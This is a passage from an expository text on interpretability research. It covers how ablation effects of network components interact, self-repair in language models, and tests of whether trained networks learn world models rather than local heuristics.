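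The curves are limited evidence about correct reasoning because people got only 71% of the problems right, so a model could become less like people by making fewer of their mistakes. The results for the model's own accuracy pointed in the same direction, but the statistical evidence was much weaker. The researchers drew the random control heads from the whole network, whereas the object-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers. Removing an early head can disturb everything after it, so random heads from the same layers would make a fairer comparison.

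## Testing whether component contributions add up

An ablation curve shows how fast performance falls, but not whether the removed components worked independently. To test that, an experimenter removes several components together and compares the drop in performance with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

Rules that contribute independently to the score should pass this test. Suppose three rules on the ring each read the list of steps and add 0.5 to the score for green. Removing one rule doesn't change what the others read, so each remaining rule still adds 0.5, and the effects of removing several rules add up. Components that build a shared variable will often fail the test. In the ten-component state network, for example, the effect of removing a writer depended on how many others were already missing.

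### The interaction term

Let $E(S)$ be the fall in the correct answer's score after removing the set of components $S$. For two components $a$ and $b$, the *interaction term* is the part of the joint damage that the separate effects don't account for:

$$I_{ab} = E(\{a,b\}) - E(\{a\}) - E(\{b\}).$$

Suppose the score is 2 with both components present and 0 with neither. Three simple arrangements give three different results:

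| Arrangement | Remove $a$ | Remove $b$ | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 to the score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Both are needed | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

A positive term means each component compensates for the loss of the other. A negative term means removing one component already causes some of the damage that removing the other would cause, for example because one takes the other's output as input.

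Larger sets can have interactions that no pair reveals. If any one of three components is enough, removing one or two costs nothing and removing all three costs 2. Every pair then looks additive. The *Möbius decomposition* handles this by giving each set $T$ its own term, which is whatever damage remains after subtracting the terms of all its smaller subsets:

$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, E(A), \qquad E(S) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} I_T.$$

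Now suppose any two of the three components are enough for the full score. Removing one component doesn't lower the score, and removing two or three lowers it by 2. Each single-component term is then 0, each pair term is +2, and the three-way term is 2 − (2 + 2 + 2) = −4. The terms add up to 0 + 6 − 4 = 2, the damage from removing all three.

Eleven components have 2,047 such terms, so measuring them all soon becomes impractical. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a shortcut. They measure how much the effect of removing a component $u$ changes once a set $S$ is already missing. That change equals the sum of all the terms that link $u$ to members of $S$:

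$$E(S \cup \{u\}) - E(S) - E(\{u\}) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}.$$

The sum can be zero even when its terms are not, because they can cancel. In the any-two-of-three example, if $S$ contains two of the components and $u$ is the third, the sum is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

### Eleven heads that complete a name

The best-studied example of a strong interaction is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit that includes three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads, which do more of the copying when those three are removed.

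Gong and colleagues measured the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. It averages 2.57 in the intact model. They then set heads to zero, one at a time and in groups:

| Removed heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven components together has almost twice the effect of removing each one separately and summing the results, whereas the effects for random sets of the same size were roughly additive. The excess comes from the interaction between the two groups, which is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 when each group is treated as one component. Within each group, the joint effect is slightly less than the sum of the single effects.

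This is strong evidence of redundancy, since either group can perform much of the other's function, but it is not evidence of a world model. All eleven heads help produce the answer to one kind of question, so the experiment can't show whether several queries share a variable. A heuristic ensemble with a spare set of rules would produce the same excess, and so would a network with two copies of a state variable.

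### Why the rest of the network responds

The gap between a head's apparent importance and the effect of removing it is larger than the table suggests. A component's *direct effect* is what it adds to the output, excluding its influence on later components. The three name movers have a direct effect of 2.52 on the margin, yet removing them lowers the margin by only 0.28. After their removal, the direct effect of the backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39. The other heads therefore contribute about as much to the self-repair as the known backups.

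McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a much larger model, the seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a certain player plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total damage was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because the loss should also harm later layers.

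Two changes explained the difference. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which gave the Hydra effect its name. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the most likely answer, also pushed it down less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. This model was trained without dropout, which Wang's group had suspected of causing such backups.

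Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the causes of self-repair by removing single attention heads while the model processed ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

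Part of the repair came from *layer normalisation*, the rescaling step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as rough.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to *erasure*, in which a later neuron cancels some of an earlier component's output. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output adds $-0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few neurons often did much of the erasure, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair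 probably has no single mechanism.

The erasure example also produces an interaction. Removing the neuron alone raises the logit by $0.7x$, which counts as damage of $-0.7x$, and removing both components costs $0.3x$. The interaction is therefore

$$0.3x - 0.3x - (-0.7x) = +0.7x.$$

Every step in this example is a weighted sum. Contributions can fail to add up just because one component takes another's output as input, even when there is no spare copy or threshold.

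### Recruited backups or standing counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe self-repair as a backup that becomes active when the primary components fail. They prove that measuring single components of the intact model can't always find such a backup. A head that writes the answer only when the name movers are missing can have the same activation and zero effect in the intact model as a head that does nothing.

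Their method therefore ranks the other 141 heads by how much each one's effect grows when the three name movers are removed. A randomly chosen known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure averaged about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

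To check that the backups produce the repair, they removed the name movers and held the eight known backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by 0.57 more than when they only removed the name movers. The extra drop was 0.90 when they instead held the eight heads that their method ranked highest, four of which were known backups. It was 0.27 for random sets of eight, with wide variation.

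Only the GPT-2 circuit has known backup heads to check against. In tests on other groups of heads in GPT-2, the method's ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, removing the primary heads along with the heads the method picked did more damage than removing them along with random heads.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation are *counterweights* that already oppose the primary signal in the intact model. On this account, no dormant component has to become active, because the ablation only removes the signal that the counterweights were opposing, as in the erasure example.

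They asked four language models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner with the same wording except for one fact. In every model, one or two "core" neurons carried 53–57% of the total effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers adjusted them by a *dose* $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a core neuron has its normal value, at $-1$ it has the value from the partner statement, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. They predicted that the contribution of a later component $r$ would follow a straight line,

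$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is now how much $r$ supports the right answer. A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B, for example, has a slope of −0.73 and an intercept of −0.33 on true statements. The line puts its contribution at −1.06 normally, −0.33 when the core is neutral, and +0.40 when the core has the value for the false statement. A backup that switches on at some level of damage should instead stay flat and then rise.

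Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a component's range. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 had a slope that clearly differed from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 weakened along with the core. They had selected all 81 for links to words about truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

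They also tested the name-completion circuit by adjusting two of the three name-mover heads and measuring ten later heads. The outputs of seven changed linearly with the adjustment, all in the direction that offset it. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head that Wang's group had already identified as working against the correct name. The next steepest was −0.13.

The two accounts differ on what the backups do in the intact model, and some of the first group's data support the second account. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of 25% and measured how much removing a backup then hurt performance. The drop grew from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, almost a straight line with no sign of a threshold. The backups also had a direct effect of 0.57 before anyone removed anything, so as a group they were never fully dormant.

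A straight line doesn't rule out backups that switch on abruptly, though, because both groups averaged over many prompts. If the backup switched on at a different level of damage for each prompt, and those levels were evenly spread, the average would also be a straight line. Plotting the response for single prompts would be a better test. Ahmad and colleagues found that a slightly curved line predicted their intermediate doses better than a straight one, and they don't rule out components that activate only after an ablation.

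The accounts also differ on head 6 in layer 10. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct effect rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are missing. Ahmad and colleagues found no clear slope for it, but they left one name mover intact and measured total rather than direct effects, so the two results may be compatible.

The disagreement matters less for testing additivity. If ablating one component makes a backup turn on or a counteracting component weaken, ablating the pair together does more damage than the sum of ablating each alone, so a positive interaction term is consistent with either mechanism.

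### How measurement creates or hides interactions

The choice of output measure can make independent contributions look dependent. Suppose two rules each add 2 to the right answer's logit margin over its only rival. The probability of the right answer is 98% with both rules, 88% with one and 50% with neither. Removing one rule lowers the probability by 10 percentage points, and removing both lowers it by 48, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Removing one rule lowers the margin by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4, so the effects on the margin add up exactly. Accuracy is an even worse measure than probability because it can stay flat while the margin falls.

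Cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, has the same problem. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split the contributions of 50 features in Pythia-6.9B into two parts that add up exactly to the whole. Removing one part of each feature raised the cross-entropy by a total of 0.69, and removing the other raised it by 1.55. Removing the whole features raised it by 1.99, less than the 2.24 obtained by adding the two separate increases.

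Logits are the better choice, but normalisation means that even they aren't a simple sum. As McGrath and colleagues show, the direct contributions of the layers add up only if the experimenter holds the scaling factor fixed. Rushing and Nanda write the effect of removing a head in the last layer as

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

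where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's direct effect.

An experimenter can remove this distortion by recording the scaling factors in the intact run and reusing them after the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this, 81% of the growth in the known backups' effect remained, so rescaling wasn't the main cause. Ahmad and colleagues put the share due to rescaling at 4.5% or less in their experiments. The 2024 estimate of 30% came from different interventions and measured a different quantity, so these figures don't contradict it.

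The replacement value matters too, and the dose scale shows why. If a core neuron has the value $v$ after an ablation, its dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of its values on the two partner statements and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus its own. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is twice as far from neutral as an actual false statement would put it. What looks like a deletion is really a strong push towards "false".

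Replacing a component with its average is safer, but it still pushed one name mover outside its normal range on 40% of prompt pairs and another on 8%. The straight-line relationships Ahmad and colleagues found also fail beyond the normal range, where the responses level off. An interaction measured outside that range may reflect an unnatural input rather than how the network usually works. Gong and colleagues tried four replacement values, and their ranking of backups worked well with all of them.

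Very small edits have the opposite problem, because they can make almost anything look additive. Suppose the output is the product of two components that both equal 1, so neither contributes anything without the other. Reducing either one by 10% lowers the output by 0.10, and reducing both lowers it by 0.19, so the interaction is only −0.01. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, so the interaction is −1. The effect of editing one component shrinks in proportion to the size of the edit, but the interaction between two components shrinks with its square. A claim of additivity should therefore be based on edits large enough to reveal an interaction, and should state their size.

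### Predicting joint ablations with a linear model

With thousands of components, an experimenter can ask how well a sum predicts the effect of removing random sets. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, did this for image classifiers and language models. For each input, they removed many random sets of components, recorded the margin each time, and fitted a linear model:

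$$f(S) \approx b + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i,$$

where $f(S)$ is the margin after removing $S$, and $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of component $i$. In the smallest image classifier they removed 10% of its 2,306 filters at a time and repeated this 50,000 times per picture. The largest had 82,944 components.

The sums correlated strongly with the measured margins for new random sets, although the design of such networks doesn't guarantee this. They also predicted the margins better than adding up the effects of removing each component alone from the intact network. One likely reason is that each $w_i$ reflects a component's average effect when many others are missing, so a backup component with no effect in the intact network can still get a positive weight.

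A good linear fit is weak evidence that components are independent, because removing random sets of components rarely reveals any particular interaction. If each trial removes 10% of the components, about 1% of trials remove both components in a given pair, about 0.1% remove all three in a given trio, and almost none remove all eleven name-completion heads. A network could therefore depend on a few strongly interacting groups even if a linear fit predicts its behavior almost perfectly on average.

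Later methods include interactions explicitly. *ProxySPEX* (2025) looks for a small number of important interactions among model components or inputs, instead of measuring every combination. In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) point out that three strong pairwise links don't show whether there is also a three-way interaction. They measure pairwise and three-way interactions in networks that classify particle collisions, by fitting a smooth function to the network's responses and taking its mixed derivatives. However, they vary the input particles rather than the network's components, so their results don't show whether the components' contributions add up.

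*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) examines the connections that can cause interactions. It scores how strongly each component acts on later attention heads and MLPs, then removes the component's output only from their inputs. In Pythia models of several sizes, the scores correlated with the resulting damage at 0.72 to 0.96 among components in the same layer. Cutting one connection leaves the component's direct effect in place, which helps show whether an interaction arises because one component reads another's output.

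### Comparing interactions across queries

Interactions become more useful for detecting a world model when the experimenter measures them separately for each query. Suppose each query on the ring has a score of 2 for the right answer, and a network has two groups of components that write a shared cell code, either of which is enough. These invented results compare it with a network that has separate rules for colour:

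| Removed together | Colour | Landmark | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of cell-code writers | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| All cell-code writers and the colour lookup | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| All cell-code writers and the landmark lookup | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Two colour rules that cover for each other | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent colour rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −2 entries arise because a lookup is useless without the cell code, so removing both does no more damage than removing either one alone. If the same set of writers interacts this way with the colour lookup on colour queries, the landmark lookup on landmark queries and the distance lookup on distance queries, it has the fan-out expected of a shared variable. As in the damage table, the experimenter also needs a query that doesn't depend on the cell, to rule out the possibility that the writers are general machinery that every query uses.

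Interactions on a single query don't favour either account. A heuristic such as "the trip was short and the last four steps were clockwise" may need two components that are useless separately, which gives a negative interaction term without any shared state. A network with a world model can also be additive. If the colour lookup takes a weighted sum of the cell code, each writer's share adds separately to the score for green, and the losses add up as they do for independent votes. A damage table would still reveal the shared code, even if every interaction term were zero.

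## Testing on new combinations and new tasks

A network that tracks the state and one that relies on local rules can give the same answers on familiar inputs, and even show the same interactions between components. They should differ on new combinations of familiar parts, because local rules may not cover those combinations. Testing this requires training data that contain every element but leave out chosen combinations.

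### A grid with 20 missing pairs

Suppose a ring has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. Each trip starts in cell $a$ and goes $b$ steps clockwise. Both numbers range from 0 to 9, so there are 100 possible trips. The experimenter trains the network on 80 and withholds 20. One balanced choice is to withhold, for each starting cell, the trips whose length is the last digit of $3a$ or $3a+5$. From cell 2, these are the trips of six steps and one step. Each starting cell, trip length and final cell then occurs in eight training trips and two withheld ones.

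Some queries make this test useless. The answer to "Did the trip start in an even-numbered cell?" depends on $a$ alone, so a rule that reads only $a$ passes. The answer to "Did the agent step from cell 9 to cell 0?" depends on both numbers, since it is yes when $a+b \ge 10$. But two single-attribute rules can get every withheld trip right if one adds $a$ to the score for "yes" and the other adds $b$. A network that copied its answer from the trip one step shorter (or one step longer, for trips of no steps) would get 19 of the 20 withheld trips right.

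"Which cell is the agent in now?" is a better query. The answer is the last digit of $a+b$, and rules that each read one attribute can't produce it. Suppose such rules contribute $u(a)$ and $v(b)$ to the score for cell 1 minus the score for cell 6:

$$m(a,b) = u(a) + v(b).$$

The training trips (0, 1) and (5, 6) both end in cell 1, so $m$ has to be positive for both. The training trips (0, 6) and (5, 1) end in cell 6, so $m$ has to be negative for both. But

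$$m(0,1) + m(5,6) = u(0)+u(5)+v(1)+v(6) = m(0,6) + m(5,1),$$

and one number can't be both positive and negative. A network that gets all the training trips right must therefore combine the two attributes somehow. If it has a separate rule for each of the 80 training trips, it has nothing for the other 20. If it adds the numbers and takes the last digit, it gets all 20 right.

Random guessing would get 10% of the withheld trips right, but a network that relies on rules may do worse. The experimenter withheld the only two trips from cell 2 that end in cell 3 or cell 8, so no training trip from cell 2 ends in either cell. A rule that lowers the scores of cells 3 and 8 after a start in cell 2 therefore helps in training but is wrong on those two trips.

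Passing this test doesn't show that the network uses the same state for different queries, because a network with a separate flawless counter for each query would pass too. To test for sharing, the experimenter can train one network to answer a query such as the colour of the final cell on all 100 trips, and a landmark query on only 80 of them. A second network trains on the same 80 landmark questions without the colour query. If only the first network answers the 20 withheld landmark questions correctly, it has probably reused what it learned for colour. The experimenter should repeat this with several random initialisations, since networks with the same training data can learn different methods.

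### Withheld openings and near-duplicates

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a copy of Othello-GPT on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree. The network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original network. Even if only a quarter of the test games began with C5, and every mistake came in one of those, the error rate in those games would be about 0.08%.

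The result rules out memorised games, as intended, but it is weak evidence against local rules. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, as the researchers acknowledge, so the network may have seen many of the test positions during training. Such overlap between training and test data is called *leakage*. Local rules about discs on a line would also work after any opening. A stricter test would withhold a combination from training, such as every game in which a disc traps exactly three others on one particular diagonal, but keep shorter traps on that diagonal and three-disc traps elsewhere. That would show whether the network has a general rule for trapping or a separate rule for each pattern.

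Near-duplicates can make a test too easy even when no test case appears in training. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained networks to continue simulated videos of simple shapes that fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, giving 70 possible sets. The researchers kept ten sets for testing, trained on up to 60, and had people judge whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

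| Sets in training | Implausible videos, familiar sets | Implausible videos, new sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The six sets in the smallest experiment included every pair of object types, so training covered all the two-object interactions, yet the network still failed on most new sets. The improvement with 60 sets is harder to interpret because the new scenes were much more like the training scenes, and the number of distinct training videos also rose from 600,000 to six million. Each of the ten sets left out of training shares three of its four objects with 16 other sets, at least seven of which were in training.

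Results also depend on whether the withheld values lie within the range of the training data. Kang and colleagues trained networks on videos of two colliding balls, leaving out square regions of the possible starting speeds. The networks did well when training data surrounded the missing region and badly when the region lay outside the range of the data. For a single ball moving at constant speed, the largest network trained on the most data had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range and 0.427 outside it. More data and larger networks did not consistently improve results outside the range.

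In another of their experiments, every ball in the training data was red and every square was blue. In all 1,400 test cases, when the opening frames showed a red square, the network turned it into a ball, and when they showed a blue ball, the network turned it into a square. In similar comparisons, colour took priority over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. The researchers conclude that the networks imitate the closest training example rather than apply general laws.

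However, colour predicted shape perfectly in that training set, so the rules "red things are balls" and "things keep their shape" fitted the data equally well. The experiment shows which rule the network learns when both fit, not whether it could learn to treat colour and shape separately. Leaving only a few combinations of colour and shape out of the training set would test that better. The networks did combine some events correctly. After training on videos in which either a red ball or a blue square moved while the other stayed still, a network could generate both moving at once.

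These were small networks trained on artificial scenes, but *World Models*, a June 2026 survey, similarly concludes that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour without enforcing physical laws.

### When part of the state survives

Longer sequences are also new combinations of familiar steps. Li, Guo and Andreas tested such sequences on their networks for tracking shuffled objects. Some networks combined neighbouring shuffles in pairs, and others first checked whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Both types were almost perfect up to about 100 shuffles, the length used in training, and then their accuracy fell steeply.

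The researchers scored the full arrangement and its odd-or-even property separately, and recorded the length at which each score fell below 98%. In the networks that only paired shuffles, both scores fell below 98% at the same length. In the networks with the odd-or-even check, the odd-or-even score stayed at or above 98% on longer sequences than the full-arrangement score did. This is good evidence that those networks compute the two parts of the state by different routes. Scoring only complete answers would not have revealed this difference.

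The two methods also led to different results on sequences longer than those in training. The researchers trained five networks in stages, on the first 10, 25, 50 and then 100 shuffles. All five mastered sequences of 25 shuffles. The two that had learned the pairing method could then handle 50 without further training, but the three that had learned the check could not. Training a network first on the odd-or-even question made it adopt the check, even if it would otherwise have learned pairing. The result of a generalisation test therefore applies to a particular trained network, not to its architecture or its task.

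### How a network extrapolates from a few examples

Grid tests and length tests both use questions from training. A test can also use a new question about the same state. Park's networks had a limited version of this when they had to place invented cities. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general test, the *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to favor one way of extrapolating when the data allow several. Unlike an ordinary probe, the inductive bias probe doesn't read the network's activations.

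On the ring, the experimenter would randomly label each cell 0 or 1, then fine-tune the network, which means training it further, on a small set of trips that each carry the label of their final cell. The experimenter would record the network's predictions for other trips, then repeat the process from the original network with new random labels. If the network extrapolates from the cell, its predictions for two trips that end in cell 4 should match in every repetition. Its predictions for a trip that ends in cell 4 and one that ends in cell 9 should match only about half the time.

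Let $\varphi(x)$ be the true state after input $x$, and $m_D(x)$ the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two measures are

$$R = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big),$$

$$D_{\text{IB}} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) \neq \varphi(x')\big).$$

$R$ measures whether the network responds similarly to inputs that share a state, and $D_{\text{IB}}$ measures whether it responds differently to inputs with different states. After rescaling, both range from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for an ideal one. An investigator needs both, as with the compression and distinction tests.

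Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to Othello and to a "lattice", a line of five positions on which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put. They used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In randomly chosen Othello games, two openings rarely reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well by detecting which moves had occurred. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 legal orderings of the same ten moves. They compared transformers with other designs, including the LSTM, a network that updates a running memory after each token. The untrained networks in the table started fine-tuning with random weights.

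| Network | Lattice: respects | Lattice: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained networks nearly always predicted legal moves, so their low scores suggest that they didn't extrapolate from the full state. But the Othello transformer scored no better on either measure after training on 20 million games than it had with random weights, which raises doubts about the measures as well as the network.

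Pretraining helped on three new tasks that depend on the board. When the task was to say which colour has more discs, fine-tuning brought the pretrained transformer to 96% accuracy and the untrained one to 75%. When it was to say whether black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, the figures were 97% and 86%. The pretrained network must have learned something useful about the board during pretraining.

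Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better probe scores adapt better to such tasks. They summarise the scores as $R/(1-D_{\text{IB}})$ and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this ratio and accuracy on the three tasks, without giving signs. Correlations calculated from their published scores for all ten networks, trained and untrained, have the same sizes but are negative, so networks with better ratios tended to be less accurate. One untrained network with a ratio of about 23 strongly affects the size of the correlations, but they are also negative among the five pretrained networks alone. A low score on this probe is therefore poor evidence that a network can't reuse its state on a new task.

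### States that allow the same next moves

As in Connect-4, different Othello boards can have the same legal moves, and networks trained to predict the next move might treat such boards alike. Vafa and colleagues calculated $D_{\text{IB}}$ separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. All five types of network distinguished states less well when the legal moves were the same. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones, and the lattice transformer scored 0.63 and 0.71.

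They also fine-tuned networks trained on one million Othello games to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. These networks seem to have recorded enough of the board to determine the legal next moves, but not always the rest. This would be a world model of a coarser state, which could support near-perfect next-move predictions but fail on questions about the full board.

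Similarity between states could also explain the first result. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves, but they are also close together. Pairs within that group are 1.3 positions apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. A network that tracked position perfectly but gave similar answers for neighbouring positions would show the same pattern. The probe also treats any two different states as equally different, so it penalises this reasonable way to extrapolate. Comparing positions 2 and 3 with positions 1 and 2 would help separate the two explanations, because both pairs are neighbours but only the first pair has the same legal moves.

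### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment is about planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the Sun,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same law answers many questions that ellipses don't.

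The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict forces and used a formula-searching program to find the law that best fit its predictions. They repeated this on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. They concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

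The comparison was not quite fair to the network. A light planet's path hardly depends on its mass, but the force on it does, so the network had to learn the scale of the forces from two labelled points that the researchers supplied for each test orbit. The comparison model, which recovered Newton's law, received the masses directly. This difference can't explain all the failures, because the network's predictions were still poor in a separate test on our own solar system, where the researchers rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered.

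Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins start with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn from data that they are close together. It can hardly calculate $1/r^2$ without accurate distances, but in the trained network a linear probe on these vectors explained only about 86% of the variation in position, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

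In smaller experiments with a wave in one dimension, the probe's unexplained variation followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $R^2$ is the share explained, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained part about 2.5 times as large, and the network needs about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up, and this version then predicted better than the one with bins.

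With a long context, the retrained network learned a Kepler-like method, fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continuing it. When the researchers restricted its attention to the immediate past, they found representations of Newton's force instead. The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\, a(r_t),$$

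where $r_t$ is now the planet's position at step $t$ and $a$ is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions give the first two terms, and the network has to work out the acceleration to get the rest. With many positions it can fit the curve and never needs a force.

The original failure is therefore weak evidence about what transformers can learn, and it doesn't show that the first network had no world model. An ellipse and a position on it describe the state well enough to predict orbits, even though they don't include force. Like a failed linear probe, a low score on the inductive bias probe is evidence only against the description of the state that the probe tested.

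### What success across many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically in *General agents contain world models* that sufficiently general competence requires a world model. They consider an agent that chooses actions to reach goals. They use "world model" to mean an estimate, for each action in each state, of the probability $p$ that the action leads to a given next state, not just a record of the current state.

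They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state, and its history and goal completely determine its next action. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem then states that its choices determine an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each such probability, with a limited error:

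$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals and at most 0.024 if it can handle 1,001.

The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose pushing a door sometimes opens it. An experimenter could let the agent choose between two goals: the door opens at most $k$ times in $n$ pushes, or it opens more than $k$ times. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal. If the experimenter raises $k$ until the choice switches, $k/n$ is then roughly the probability that a push opens the door.

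This argument doesn't work for goals that depend only on the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can choose perfectly for all such goals without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities, because it has to identify only the best action, not how likely each result is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to less restricted settings and needs only goals with two alternatives.

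The theorem concerns the information in an agent's behaviour, not how the agent computes that behaviour, so it doesn't settle the dispute about heuristics. A huge table with a good action for every history and goal would "contain" a world model in this sense, and so would a heuristic ensemble with enough accurate rules. The theorem does imply that an agent can't succeed at every long goal if its choices reflect a badly wrong picture of what its actions do. No practical test can check every goal, but the proof needs only a small subset of them. The researchers also recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the required competence.

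### Forecasting behaviour from internal evidence

If internal evidence reveals a network's method, it should help predict what the network will do on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 270 small transformers that classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had unequal numbers and was improperly nested. A network could therefore classify them using either a counting rule or a nesting rule. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers but improper nesting, so the two rules gave opposite answers.

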